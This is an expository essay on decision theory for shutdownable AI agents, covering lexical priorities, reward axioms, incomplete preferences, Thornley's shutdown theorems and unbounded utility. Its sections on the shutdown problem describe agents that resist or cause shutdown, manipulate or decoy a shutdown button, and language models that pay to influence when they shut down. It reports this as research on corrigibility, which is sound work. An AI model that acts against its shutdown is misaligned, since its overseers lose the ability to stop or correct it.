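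Measurement errors make matters worse for the lexical robot. If it has learned to estimate its chance of complying, two options with the same true chance will usually get slightly different estimates, and the robot will choose between them based on noise.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise the problem for a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave this rule lexical priority might refuse to take the car to fetch coffee. They think "shut down when told" is more tractable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. Preparation makes shutting down safer, but it doesn't remove small differences in the chance that the robot receives and carries out the instruction.

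Their model allows a better reply, because a is part of the act the robot chooses. If the first criterion concerns only the robot's own choice when it receives an instruction, the robot can be practically certain of satisfying it, and acts will often tie on it. Huemer considers a similar defence of absolute rules that forbid only intentional harm, and answers that people can't be completely certain of their own intentions. A robot's choices are probably easier to check than a person's intentions. But a criterion this narrow gives the robot no reason to stay within range or keep its receiver working, and adding a criterion for that brings the small probabilities back.

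### Thresholds

Huemer considers two other ways to treat risk. The first applies the priority only when the agent is certain that an act would break the rule. Agents are almost never certain, so the priority would almost never matter. The second, which is more promising, sets a threshold below which the agent may weigh a risk against other goods.

Smith and Jackson test this idea with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be innocent because he may not be acting on purpose. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but a risk of up to 5 per cent of doing so is acceptable. If the skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, shooting him is allowed. Suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people. Shooting either one is allowed, but shooting both carries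 a 7.8 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the threshold. Huemer objects that if it is wrong to do both acts, they can't each be right regardless of whether the other is done.

This is a practical problem for a robot that runs many errands. With a threshold of one in a million, the robot could run a thousand errands at a risk of 0.9 in a million each. The total risk would be about 0.0009, or 900 times the threshold.

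Ignoring small differences between risks, instead of small risks, also leads to cycles. Suppose three options carry risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million, and their tasks are worth 1, 2 and 3. A robot that ignores differences below one in a million prefers the second option to the first and the third to the second, but it prefers the first to the third because the difference in risk is too large to ignore. The robot keeps a limited form of lexical priority, but its preferences are no longer transitive.

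Martin Smith's solution is to decide which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. If two outcomes are each abnormal enough to ignore, the possibility that one or the other happens is too, so negligible risks can't add up to a serious one. However, an agent then can't ignore a risk just because it is tiny. In a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, some ticket has to win, and no ticket's win is more abnormal than any other's, so none of these outcomes is negligible. A robot that would miss a shutdown instruction if one particular ticket won would have to put avoiding that risk ahead of its tasks.

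Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Morality, Uncertainty* that critics have failed to distinguish between several kinds of theory that include absolute constraints, and he proves both possibility and impossibility results about them. So the objection makes the simplest lexical robot useless, but it doesn't defeat every such theory.

The threshold could also apply to the robot's whole policy, so that the robot maximises task value while keeping its total chance of disobeying below, say, 1 per cent. This prevents small risks from accumulating past the limit and lets the robot fetch coffee. But near the limit, a one-in-a-trillion difference in risk can still determine which policy the robot chooses, and its preferences still violate the continuity axiom.

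Suppose plan A never disobeys and does a task worth 5, while plan B disobeys with probability 2 per cent and does a task worth 10. The robot prefers A because B is over the limit. It prefers plan D to both, because D also does a task worth 10 and disobeys with probability 1 per cent, which is exactly the limit. Any gamble between D and B that gives B a positive probability is over the limit and therefore worse than A, so no gamble between them is exactly as good as A.

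This robot violates the independence axiom too. Suppose plan C does nothing and never disobeys. A coin toss between A and C has an expected task value of 2.5. A coin toss between B and C has an expected task value of 5 and a 1 per cent chance of disobedience, which is within the limit, so the robot prefers the second toss even though it prefers A to B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses similar examples to show that reinforcement learning problems with constraints can violate both axioms.

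### Rewards and the continuity axiom

Bowling and colleagues examine Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals. They describe goals as preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

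The fifth axiom concerns adding the same first step t to two histories A and B. It requires the difference in value between them to change by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. If we write tA for the history that begins with t and continues with A, this means that

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

It follows that u(tA) − γ(t)u(A) is the same number for every history A. If we call this number r(t), then u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is a discounted sum of rewards.

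The first four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises utility. The fifth determines whether the reward can depend on the latest step alone. A lexical robot violates continuity, one of the first four, so no numerical reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can represent its preferences between lotteries. Bowling and colleagues mention Hausner's lists as one way to handle goals with several objectives, such as those of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

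*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that someone who accepts the reward hypothesis cannot have goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Designers may accept this limit without noticing. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as a notation whose meaning is the preferences they express. On this view, if a robot's task values run from 0 to 10 and the results of its acts are certain, a compliance bonus of 11 means the same as a bonus of one million. When the results are uncertain, the two bonuses express very different preferences about risk.

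Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real-valued rewards are too limited for artificial general intelligence. Suppose a surgical robot can make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If a significant difference always corresponds to at least r units of reward, for some fixed r > 0, then n steps down the series lower the reward by at least nr units. For large enough n, this exceeds any finite penalty for killing the patient. Real-valued rewards therefore can't give every significant difference at least r units and still rank killing the patient below every mistake in the series.

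Alexander gives an example in which replacing infinite rewards with very large finite ones changes what the agent should do. A red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing on other presses. An agent that wants infinite rewards should keep pressing blue. But if the designer replaces each infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent eventually does better by switching to red. After press number 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, so blue gives less per press than red. The designer could make the rewards grow to match the waiting times, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the right answer into the reward, which is possible only because the example is so simple.

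This example illustrates well how a finite weight can fail when there is no limit on what it has to outweigh. It gives much less support to Alexander's conclusion that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to general intelligence, because an agent trained with real-valued rewards can understand and attempt a task even if no real number measures success at it exactly.

Alexander suggests training agents on preferences instead of numbers, or using a larger number system. The simplest such system he considers is the formal Laurent series, which are sums of powers of an infinitely small quantity ε. A robot with two levels of priority needs only two terms, c/ε + v. Two such sums are compared by c first, and by v only if their c values are equal. Richer systems such as the surreal numbers allow more levels, but Alexander hesitates to call them practical.

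### Ranked components with finite weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent whose utility has five components. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The utility is a weighted sum of these components, so the agent satisfies the continuity axiom, even though Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic.

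The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on lower components can make up for a loss on a higher one. This is possible because Nayebi assumes that task utility always lies between −B and B. For example, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects must be more than 2B/m times the weight on the task, where m is the size of the smallest penalty the proof has to cover. This is the same rule as before, that a weight must exceed d/δ, with m in place of δ. If B is 10, m is 0.1 and the task has a weight of 1, then weights of 320, 250, 202 and 201 on the other four components meet all of Nayebi's conditions. If m is instead one trillionth, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects alone must exceed 20 trillion.

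Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy always defers to the human, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. If the agent has learned the components imperfectly, its chance of failing is at most proportional to the size of the errors. Finite weights help here because they let the agent disregard errors that are small compared with the gaps between the weights.

The extension to several rounds covers only very impatient agents. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights, plus B times the task weight. One of these margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while Nayebi's other conditions make M more than 4.5 times that weight. These conditions can all hold only if γ is below 0.1, so a reward in the next round counts for less than a tenth of the same reward now.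 A more patient agent with these weights might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Later rounds also have high-priority components, and together these can outweigh a lower-priority component in the present round. Replacing the weights with a true lexical order wouldn't solve this problem, because an agent that ranked its total deference across all rounds lexically above honesty would lie today if lying made it even slightly more likely to defer tomorrow.

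## Agents that find some outcomes incomparable

The lexical robot can rank every pair of options. Another design for an agent that accepts shutdown uses incomplete preferences, meaning that some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equally good. The agent is designed to have no preference between shutting down now and later.

A small improvement to one option shows whether two options are equally good or incomparable. Someone who finds two cups of coffee equally good will take the one that comes with a free biscuit. But someone who can't rank a career in law against a career in music probably still can't rank them when the law firm adds $100 to the salary.

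The completeness axiom explicitly excludes agents that find some outcomes incomparable. Continuity assumptions exclude many of them even without that axiom, because a theorem David Schmeidler published in 1971 shows that continuity implies completeness under certain conditions.

### Schmeidler's theorem

Suppose the options form a connected space, and the agent's preferences are transitive and rank every option at least as good as itself. Suppose also that two continuity conditions hold for every option x:

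- Closed comparison sets: the options at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do the options that x is at least as good as.
- Open comparison sets: the options strictly better than x form an open set, and so do the options strictly worse.

If the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another, its preferences are complete.

The closed condition requires that if every option in a converging sequence is at least as good as x, the limit is too, and likewise if x is at least as good as every option in the sequence. The open condition requires a strict preference to remain after any small enough change in the options. The two conditions are equivalent for complete preferences, because an option is then strictly better than x exactly when x is not at least as good as that option. When preferences are incomplete, x may also fail to be at least as good as an option because the two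 can't be compared, so the open condition doesn't follow from the closed one.

The proof uses the fact that the only subsets of a connected space that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space. Giarlotta and Watson, in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, break it into these steps:

1. Let x be strictly better than y. The options that are strictly worse than x or strictly better than y form an open set. Replacing "strictly" with "weakly" adds nothing to this set. For example, an option exactly as good as x is strictly better than y, so it was already included. The set is therefore also closed, and it contains y, so it is the whole space. Every option is worse than x or better than y.
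2. Let a and b be incomparable. The options strictly worse than both form an open set. Again, "weakly" adds nothing, since if b were at least as good as some option that was exactly as good as a, then b would be at least as good as a. So the set is also closed. It doesn't contain a, so it is empty. In the same way, no option is strictly better than both.
3. Take x, y, a and b as above. By step 1, a is better than y or worse than x. If a is better than y, apply step 1 to a and y: b is worse than a or better than y. Since b isn't comparable with a, it must be better than y. But then y is worse than both a and b, which contradicts step 2. If a is worse than x, the same reasoning makes x better than both. So no two options are incomparable.

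Suppose a buyer rates houses for quiet and for light, each on a continuous scale, and considers one house at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both criteria. Houses rated (3, 1) and (1, 3) are incomparable. The plane is connected and the closed condition holds, so the open condition must fail. A house rated (3, 2) is strictly better than one rated (2, 2), but a house rated (3, 2 − ε) isn't comparable with the (2, 2) house, however small ε is.

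The buyer could instead prefer a different house only if it is strictly better on both criteria. The open condition then holds but the closed condition fails, because (3, 2 + 1/n) is better than (2, 2) for every n, while the limit (3, 2) is not. If preferences are incomplete and not trivial, no topology can satisfy both conditions and keep the space connected. Giarlotta and Watson point out that any topology satisfying both conditions must include certain sets determined by the preferences, and these sets already disconnect the space.

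### A technical condition with consequences for behaviour

Schmeidler warned in his article that topological conditions, which theorists assume only so that they can use mathematical tools, may imply "a very restrictive condition". Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, add that no finite number of observations can refute continuity. However small a change an observer tests, the preference might still hold under a smaller one.

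Incompleteness is easier to detect. Suppose an agent reliably chooses an improved version of A over A, but picks at random between A and B, and also between the improved version and B. The agent doesn't seem to find A and B equally good. A theorist who assumes continuity for convenience, on a connected space and with transitive preferences, also rules out this pattern of choices, which people or machines might show.

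Khan and Uyanık also prove results in the other direction. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) states one consequence, that the space must be connected if every nontrivial preference satisfying Schmeidler's conditions is complete. On a space made of two separate intervals, for example, an agent can satisfy both continuity conditions while ranking the points within each interval by size and leaving points in different intervals unranked. A space of only two isolated points is an exception if every option has to be at least as good as itself.

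### Three theorems about a shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is difficult.

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and reliably tries to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that it prefers better chances of better outcomes. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated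 the button, and that shifting probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference to it. The theorem doesn't assume completeness or continuity.

The Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences will usually have some preference about the button. If such an agent lacks a preference between two options, it finds them equally good, so anything better than one is better than the other. Suppose the agent prefers finding more facts to fewer, and can find between 0 and 5 facts whether shutdown comes early or late. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to manipulate the button.

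The Third Theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and considers a final step with no facts no better or worse than shutting down before it. By transitivity, it prefers finding no facts at step 1 and 101 at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1 and then shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to stay on for another step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would give up 90. It would refuse to give up 50 only if the factor were below about 0.495, and an agent that impatient would be of little use. With other preferences, a patient agent may instead make sacrifices to cause shutdown.

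*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) questions how much the First Theorem shows about agents that people have asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would like to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to stay on and still prefer to shut down once asked, either because it takes the request as a sign of danger or because it cares about respecting the request, as the lexical robot does through its bonus for compliance. Thornley is sceptical of training an aversion to manipulating the button. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, and might still make a decoy button, for example. Its aversion may also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity.

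### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The Second and Third Theorems both assume completeness, which Thornley (2025) proposes to drop in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. A trajectory is a history that ends when the agent shuts down, and its length is the number of steps before that. The proposed agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if both trajectories were short, or if both were long. But it would have no preference between a short trajectory with 5 facts and a long one with any number of facts, and would choose between them at random.

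Schmeidler's theorem doesn't exclude these preferences between trajectories. Lengths are whole numbers, so trajectories of different lengths form separate pieces of the space, even if the agent's achievements vary continuously. Giarlotta and Watson show that on each connected piece, a preference that satisfies the continuity conditions either is complete or contains no strict preference. Thornley's agent can have complete preferences among trajectories of the same length and no preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

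The space of lotteries, by contrast, is connected. A lottery that gives a long trajectory with probability p and a short one otherwise changes smoothly from a certain short trajectory to a certain long one as p rises from 0 to 1. In 2011, Juan Dubra proved an analogue of Schmeidler's theorem for lotteries over finitely many prizes. If the agent's preferences between lotteries are transitive, they must therefore violate at least one of the two continuity conditions.

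### A set of utility functions

Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to do expected-utility theory without assuming completeness, by using a set of utility functions instead of one. As Gorno and Rivello describe it, the agent considers one lottery at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. This theory assumes the closed condition but not the open one. The house buyer is a simple example, with one function for quiet and another for light.

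A set of utility functions can also represent Thornley's preferences between trajectories. The set contains one function for each real number K, which assigns utility c + Kn to a trajectory of length n with c paperclips. If two trajectories have the same length, Kn cancels and every function gives more utility to the one with more paperclips. If the lengths differ, functions with large positive K give more utility to the longer trajectory and those with large negative K give more to the shorter one, so the agent has no preference between them.

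This isn't enough to make the agent accept shutdown. Thornley gives an example in which an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or pay one paperclip to resist it:

| | Probability of length 1 | Paperclips at length 1 | Probability of length 2 | Paperclips at length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |

An ordinary maximiser of expected paperclips resists, since that gives 1.8 on average instead of 1.2. For the function with constant K, the advantage of resisting is 0.6 + 0.8K, which is positive for K = 0 and negative for K = −1. The functions rank the two options differently, so the agent has no preference between them and may resist at random.

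Thornley's solution is to add a condition called Neutrality. It applies when two lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths. If one lottery is at least as good as the other at each of those lengths, and better at some length, the agent must choose it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. In the example, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at either length, so a neutral agent allows it. Thornley compares this to a customer with no preference between ice-cream flavours, who wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel that selects the flavour.

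But Neutrality also conflicts with the closed condition. Suppose trajectory a is better than trajectory b, both of length 1, and let l be a trajectory of length 2. For any p and q strictly between 0 and 1, a neutral agent prefers a lottery that gives l with probability p and otherwise a to one that gives l with probability q and otherwise b. As p shrinks to 0 and then q rises to 1, the closed condition implies that a is at least as good as l. If l is better than some other trajectory of length 2, the same argument with the lengths exchanged implies that l is at least as good as every trajectory of length 1. Since a is at least as good as l, a is then also at least as good as every trajectory of length 1, which is false if any of them is better than a.

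The weaker continuity condition therefore allows incomplete preferences but rules out the condition that makes Thornley's agents accept shutdown. Thornley assumes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity, only for lotteries over trajectories of a single length. With some further conditions, the agent then chooses between lotteries by adding up its expected utilities at each possible length, without weighting them by how probable each length is.

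This rule lets the agent invest. In another of Thornley's examples, one action earns a dollar at step 1 and nothing later, while the other earns nothing at step 1 and three dollars at step 2 if the agent is still running. The totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for the first action and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent invests. Investing is sensible if the agent has a 99 per cent chance of reaching step 2. But it would also invest with a 1 per cent chance, when investing earns 3 cents on average and the other action earns a dollar. It takes the dollar only when the chance is exactly 0. Designers can give some lengths more weight than others during training, but fixed weights won't match probabilities that change.

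The discontinuity occurs where the probability of some length reaches 0. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives a possible length a probability of 0, because no later evidence could raise it. If finitely many lengths are possible and all have positive probability, the rule ranks every pair of lotteries, so the agent's preferences among them are complete. Small changes in a lottery also produce only small changes in the total, so these preferences can satisfy both of Schmeidler's conditions. The agent's incomparable options matter for its training and for the proof of Neutrality, but they need not show in its choices after deployment.

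### Exploitation by trades

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that a trader can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the fact-finding agent has a short trajectory with 5 facts. A trader offers it a long trajectory with 3 facts, and since the agent has no preference between the two, it may accept. The trader then offers a short trajectory with 4 facts, and the agent may accept that too. It now has a strictly worse trajectory than it started with, and the trader can continue until the agent has no facts left.

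The agent can protect itself through a form of resolute choice, refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. For example, after trading a short trajectory with 5 facts for a long one with 3, it refuses a short one with 4. This stops the exploitation without requiring complete preferences, though the agent has to remember its earlier choices. The refusal can also change how the agent behaves towards shutdown. By keeping the long trajectory here, the agent acts as if it preferred to stay on.

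If every option leaves every length possible, this series of trades can't arise, because the agent can rank all the lotteries it is offered. But ignoring the probabilities of lengths gives a trader another way to exploit the agent. Suppose the agent will run for either one or two steps. A warning light comes on with probability 0.9 if the agent will run for one step and 0.1 if it will run for two. When the light is on, a trader offers a bet that costs the agent 1 if it runs for one step and pays it 1.1 if it runs for two. When the light is off, the trader offers the reverse bet.

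The agent adds −1 and 1.1 and accepts either bet. But whichever length is the true one, it has a 90 per cent chance of taking the losing side, and its expected result is 0.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.79. Before it sees the light, the agent therefore ranks refusing both bets higher. So it still needs to make plans and stick to them, even when none of its options are incomparable.

### Training neutral agents

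Neutrality prevents resistance only if resisting makes the agent do worse at some trajectory length and better at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always so, since resisting takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goals. An exception is an agent that would see surviving after resisting as evidence of its own power, and so expects to make many more paperclips if it resists and survives. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, this effort raises the agent's chance of surviving to the second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

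Thornley and co-authors train agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent repeats a trajectory length. The agent learns to vary the length at random and to do as well as it can at each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first tested this on simple agents that move around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to deep reinforcement learning and language models. Their grid agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher, depending on the learning algorithm, on usefulness in new environments than agents trained with a more conventional reward.

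They also gave language models a kind of choice that wasn't in the training, in which a model could pay to influence when it would shut down. A fully neutral model would never pay. Training substantially lowered the average probability of paying, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59 per cent to 1 per cent for Qwen, and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama.

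The usefulness score compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a trajectory of the same length, so it does not count coins lost by ending the game sooner. Thorstad describes a grid in which pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and brings more coins within reach. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers, and still gets a perfect score. Thorstad calls the lost coins a "safety tax" and notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem.

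The same problem can arise when the agent is uncertain how long it will run. A neutral robot won't spend a coin on changing its own oil if the only benefit is a longer working life, because however long it runs, it does better with the coin than without it. Its owners would have to change the oil themselves or make the oil change part of its task.

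## Value without an upper limit

An agent can rank every pair of outcomes, give lexical priority to none of them, and still run into trouble if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. The standard example is the St Petersburg lottery, which Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if the first head comes on toss n, the prize is worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The expected utility is

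½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is more than any finite number. Yet every possible prize is finite, and most are small. The chance of winning more than 1,000 units is one in 512.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't exclude an agent with unbounded utility, such as one that values every extra year of happy life equally. Their theorem covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and the agent ranks all of those by expected utility. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* therefore treats the extension to infinite lotteries as a separate hypothesis about rationality. (A continuous utility function on a compact space of histories avoids the problem, because it is bounded.)

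### A lottery that is better than itself

Paul Christiano proved in 2022 that the difficulty doesn't come from adding up utilities. The proof assumes only three things about which lotteries an agent considers better than others:

- Antisymmetry: no two lotteries A and B are each better than the other.
- Unbounded values: there are outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, … such that an even chance of X₀ or X₁ is better than X₀, an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁, an even chance of X₀ or X₃ is better than X₂, and so on. Measured from X₀, each outcome is more than twice as good as the last.
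- Dominance: replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Let L be the lottery that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace each prize as follows:

| Probability | Prize in L | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | even chance of X₀ or X₁ |
| 1/4 | X₁ | even chance of X₀ or X₂ |
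| 1/8 | X₂ | even chance of X₀ or X₃ |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives X₀ with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on, so it is the same lottery as L. L is therefore better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry. If the list of prizes ended at X₁₀, the last replacement would need a new prize, X₁₁, and the two lotteries would differ.

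The proof doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive. Someone could still reject dominance for lotteries like L by arguing that improving the parts of something infinitely good needn't make it better. Christiano's second proof uses a weaker principle, that a lottery is worse than X₀ if all its parts are worse, and better if all its parts are better. This proof requires outcomes that alternate between good and bad, each more than twice as far from X₀ as the last.

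Suppose the prizes' utilities, measured from X₀, are 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Their contributions to expected utility are then 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, 2.53125 and so on. If we group these in pairs from the start, the pairs add up to −0.25, −0.5625 and so on. Each pair is a lottery worse than X₀, so the whole lottery is worse than X₀. If we instead set aside the first prize, which is better than X₀, and pair up the rest, the pairs add up to 0.375, 0.84375 and so on, so the whole lottery is better than X₀.

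An agent could avoid this second contradiction by setting a limit on how bad outcomes can be but not on how good they can be. That seems hard to defend, since the badness of extra suffering is at least as plausibly unlimited as the goodness of extra happiness.

### Lotteries that nobody has to offer

An agent can face a lottery like the St Petersburg game simply by being uncertain, as Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite*, even though no casino could pay the game's larger prizes. Suppose a civilisation has a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the agent considers every value between 0 and 1 per cent equally likely. Risks between 0.1 and 1 per cent contribute about 230 years to the civilisation's expected lifespan. Risks between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent contribute another 230 years, and so does each further tenfold step down. The expected lifespan is therefore infinite, although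 it is finite for every particular risk above zero.

A universal agent such as AIXI can't avoid these lotteries if its utility is unbounded. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) models the environment as an unknown function. The agent enters a whole number, gets one back, and has a utility for each possible result. After trying finitely many inputs, it gives every computable function that fits the results a positive probability with a computable lower bound. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded.

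If the function is bounded, convergence is immediate. For the other direction, fix an untried input and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for it, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function F can be above B for every n. If one were, we could write a program that finds its own position p in the list and outputs F(p), so B(p) would be at least F(p), which is a contradiction. Adding a constant to F extends this argument to functions that are above B from some point on. So B(n) exceeds every computable function for infinitely many n.

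We can turn the program that outputs B(n) into a hypothesis about the environment. On inputs the agent has tried, the hypothesis gives the known results. On any other input, it searches for and returns an output whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(n). Since this conversion is mechanical, the hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(n) for some computable function q. B(n) is larger than q(n) for infinitely many n, and for each such n the hypothesis contributes a term with an absolute value of at least 1 to the agent's expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

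This happens because a short program can describe an enormous number. Specifying n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so a universal prior gives the hypothesis "the next result is worth 10^(10ⁿ)" a weight of at least c/n², for some constant c. Between n = 10 and n = 100, this lower limit falls by a factor of 100, while the value rises from a number with ten billion digits to one with 10¹⁰⁰ digits. A single program can even implement a St Petersburg lottery by drawing a prize at random and searching for a result worth at least that much. If the program is 1,000 bits long, its weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and an infinite expectation multiplied by 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is still infinite.

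More data doesn't help, because there are always hypotheses that fit all the data so far and predict enormous utility later. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act and observe step by step. The environments in this proof yield huge utility whatever the agent does, so every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility. The agent therefore has no basis for choosing one policy over another, even one that pursues a particular long shot.

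If each step offers only finitely many possible observations, compactness implies that every computable utility function is bounded. The theorem still covers some uncomputable utility functions, such as the number of steps for which a lamp stays lit, because whenever that number exceeds a given level, a finite stretch of history is enough to establish this. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because the sum of its discounted rewards is bounded.

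A cruder agent that adds up only the possibilities it has noticed is open to what Yudkowsky called Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom wrote up as a dialogue in 2009. A stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magic to provide an enormous benefit in return. If the agent gives the promise one chance in 10¹⁵, the stranger only has to promise more than 10¹⁵ times what $5 is worth to the agent. An agent that trusts larger promises less is still vulnerable if its trust falls more slowly than the promises grow. If the agent's utility is bounded and $5 is worth a ten-millionth of its whole range, it refuses any promise it gives less than a one in ten million chance, however large.

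### Sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee, in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), constructed one against any agent with unbounded utility. Yudkowsky's post *Trust in Bayes* gives a version in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails:

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tail is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
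| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 22 if it is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | 0.03125 |

The series continues forever, and every bet has a positive expected gain. But an agent that accepts them all loses 1 unit overall, no matter when the first tail comes. If it comes on toss 3, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. The stakes roughly double each time, so for an agent with bounded utility, eventually no prize would be large enough to make the next bet attractive. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* restates the argument as a compelling but incomplete case for bounded utility.

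Yudkowsky replies that the agent can accept the first ten bets and stop. Its expected gain is then about 0.4995, because it has one chance in 2,048 of winning 3,069 units and otherwise loses at most 1. Accepting more bets would be slightly better, and there is no best number to accept, but the agent doesn't have to accept them all. The reply therefore succeeds against McGee's argument, which depends on the agent accepting infinitely many bets. A bound on utility wouldn't guarantee a best option, since the agent in the waiting problem has no best plan even though its utility never exceeds 1.

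*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a certain loss that takes only two decisions. Lin values money linearly and has a ticket for a St Petersburg lottery with prizes in dollars. Someone in another town offers to swap it for a ticket in a separate, identical lottery and add $100. The trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. On arrival she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so staying at home was certain to be better. The loss can't be blamed on the lack of a best plan, because staying at home was a perfectly good option.

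Lin can lose money even if she foresees the swap. In a variation, the visitor will tell her what her ticket has won, then offer to exchange it for an undecided one if she pays $100. Lin knows she would accept, because any result would disappoint her. Beforehand, she would rather keep her ticket than make the exchange, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could instead have listened, kept her ticket and saved the $50.

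Russell and Isaacs trace these failures to the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, an agent that would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question should prefer that option now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Lin would prefer the other ticket whatever she learned about the result of either one, so by the principle she should prefer each ticket to the other in advance, which is impossible. Savage's theory already requires the principle for questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for it, such as that an agent shouldn't pay to avoid information, apply equally to questions with infinitely many.

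Lin could also resolve in advance to make the swap and then stick to her plan. Russell and Isaacs regard this as abandoning the guidance of decision theory. This would be a smaller concession for an agent that needs resolute choice anyway, as one with incomplete preferences does, but the agent would still be acting against its current preferences.

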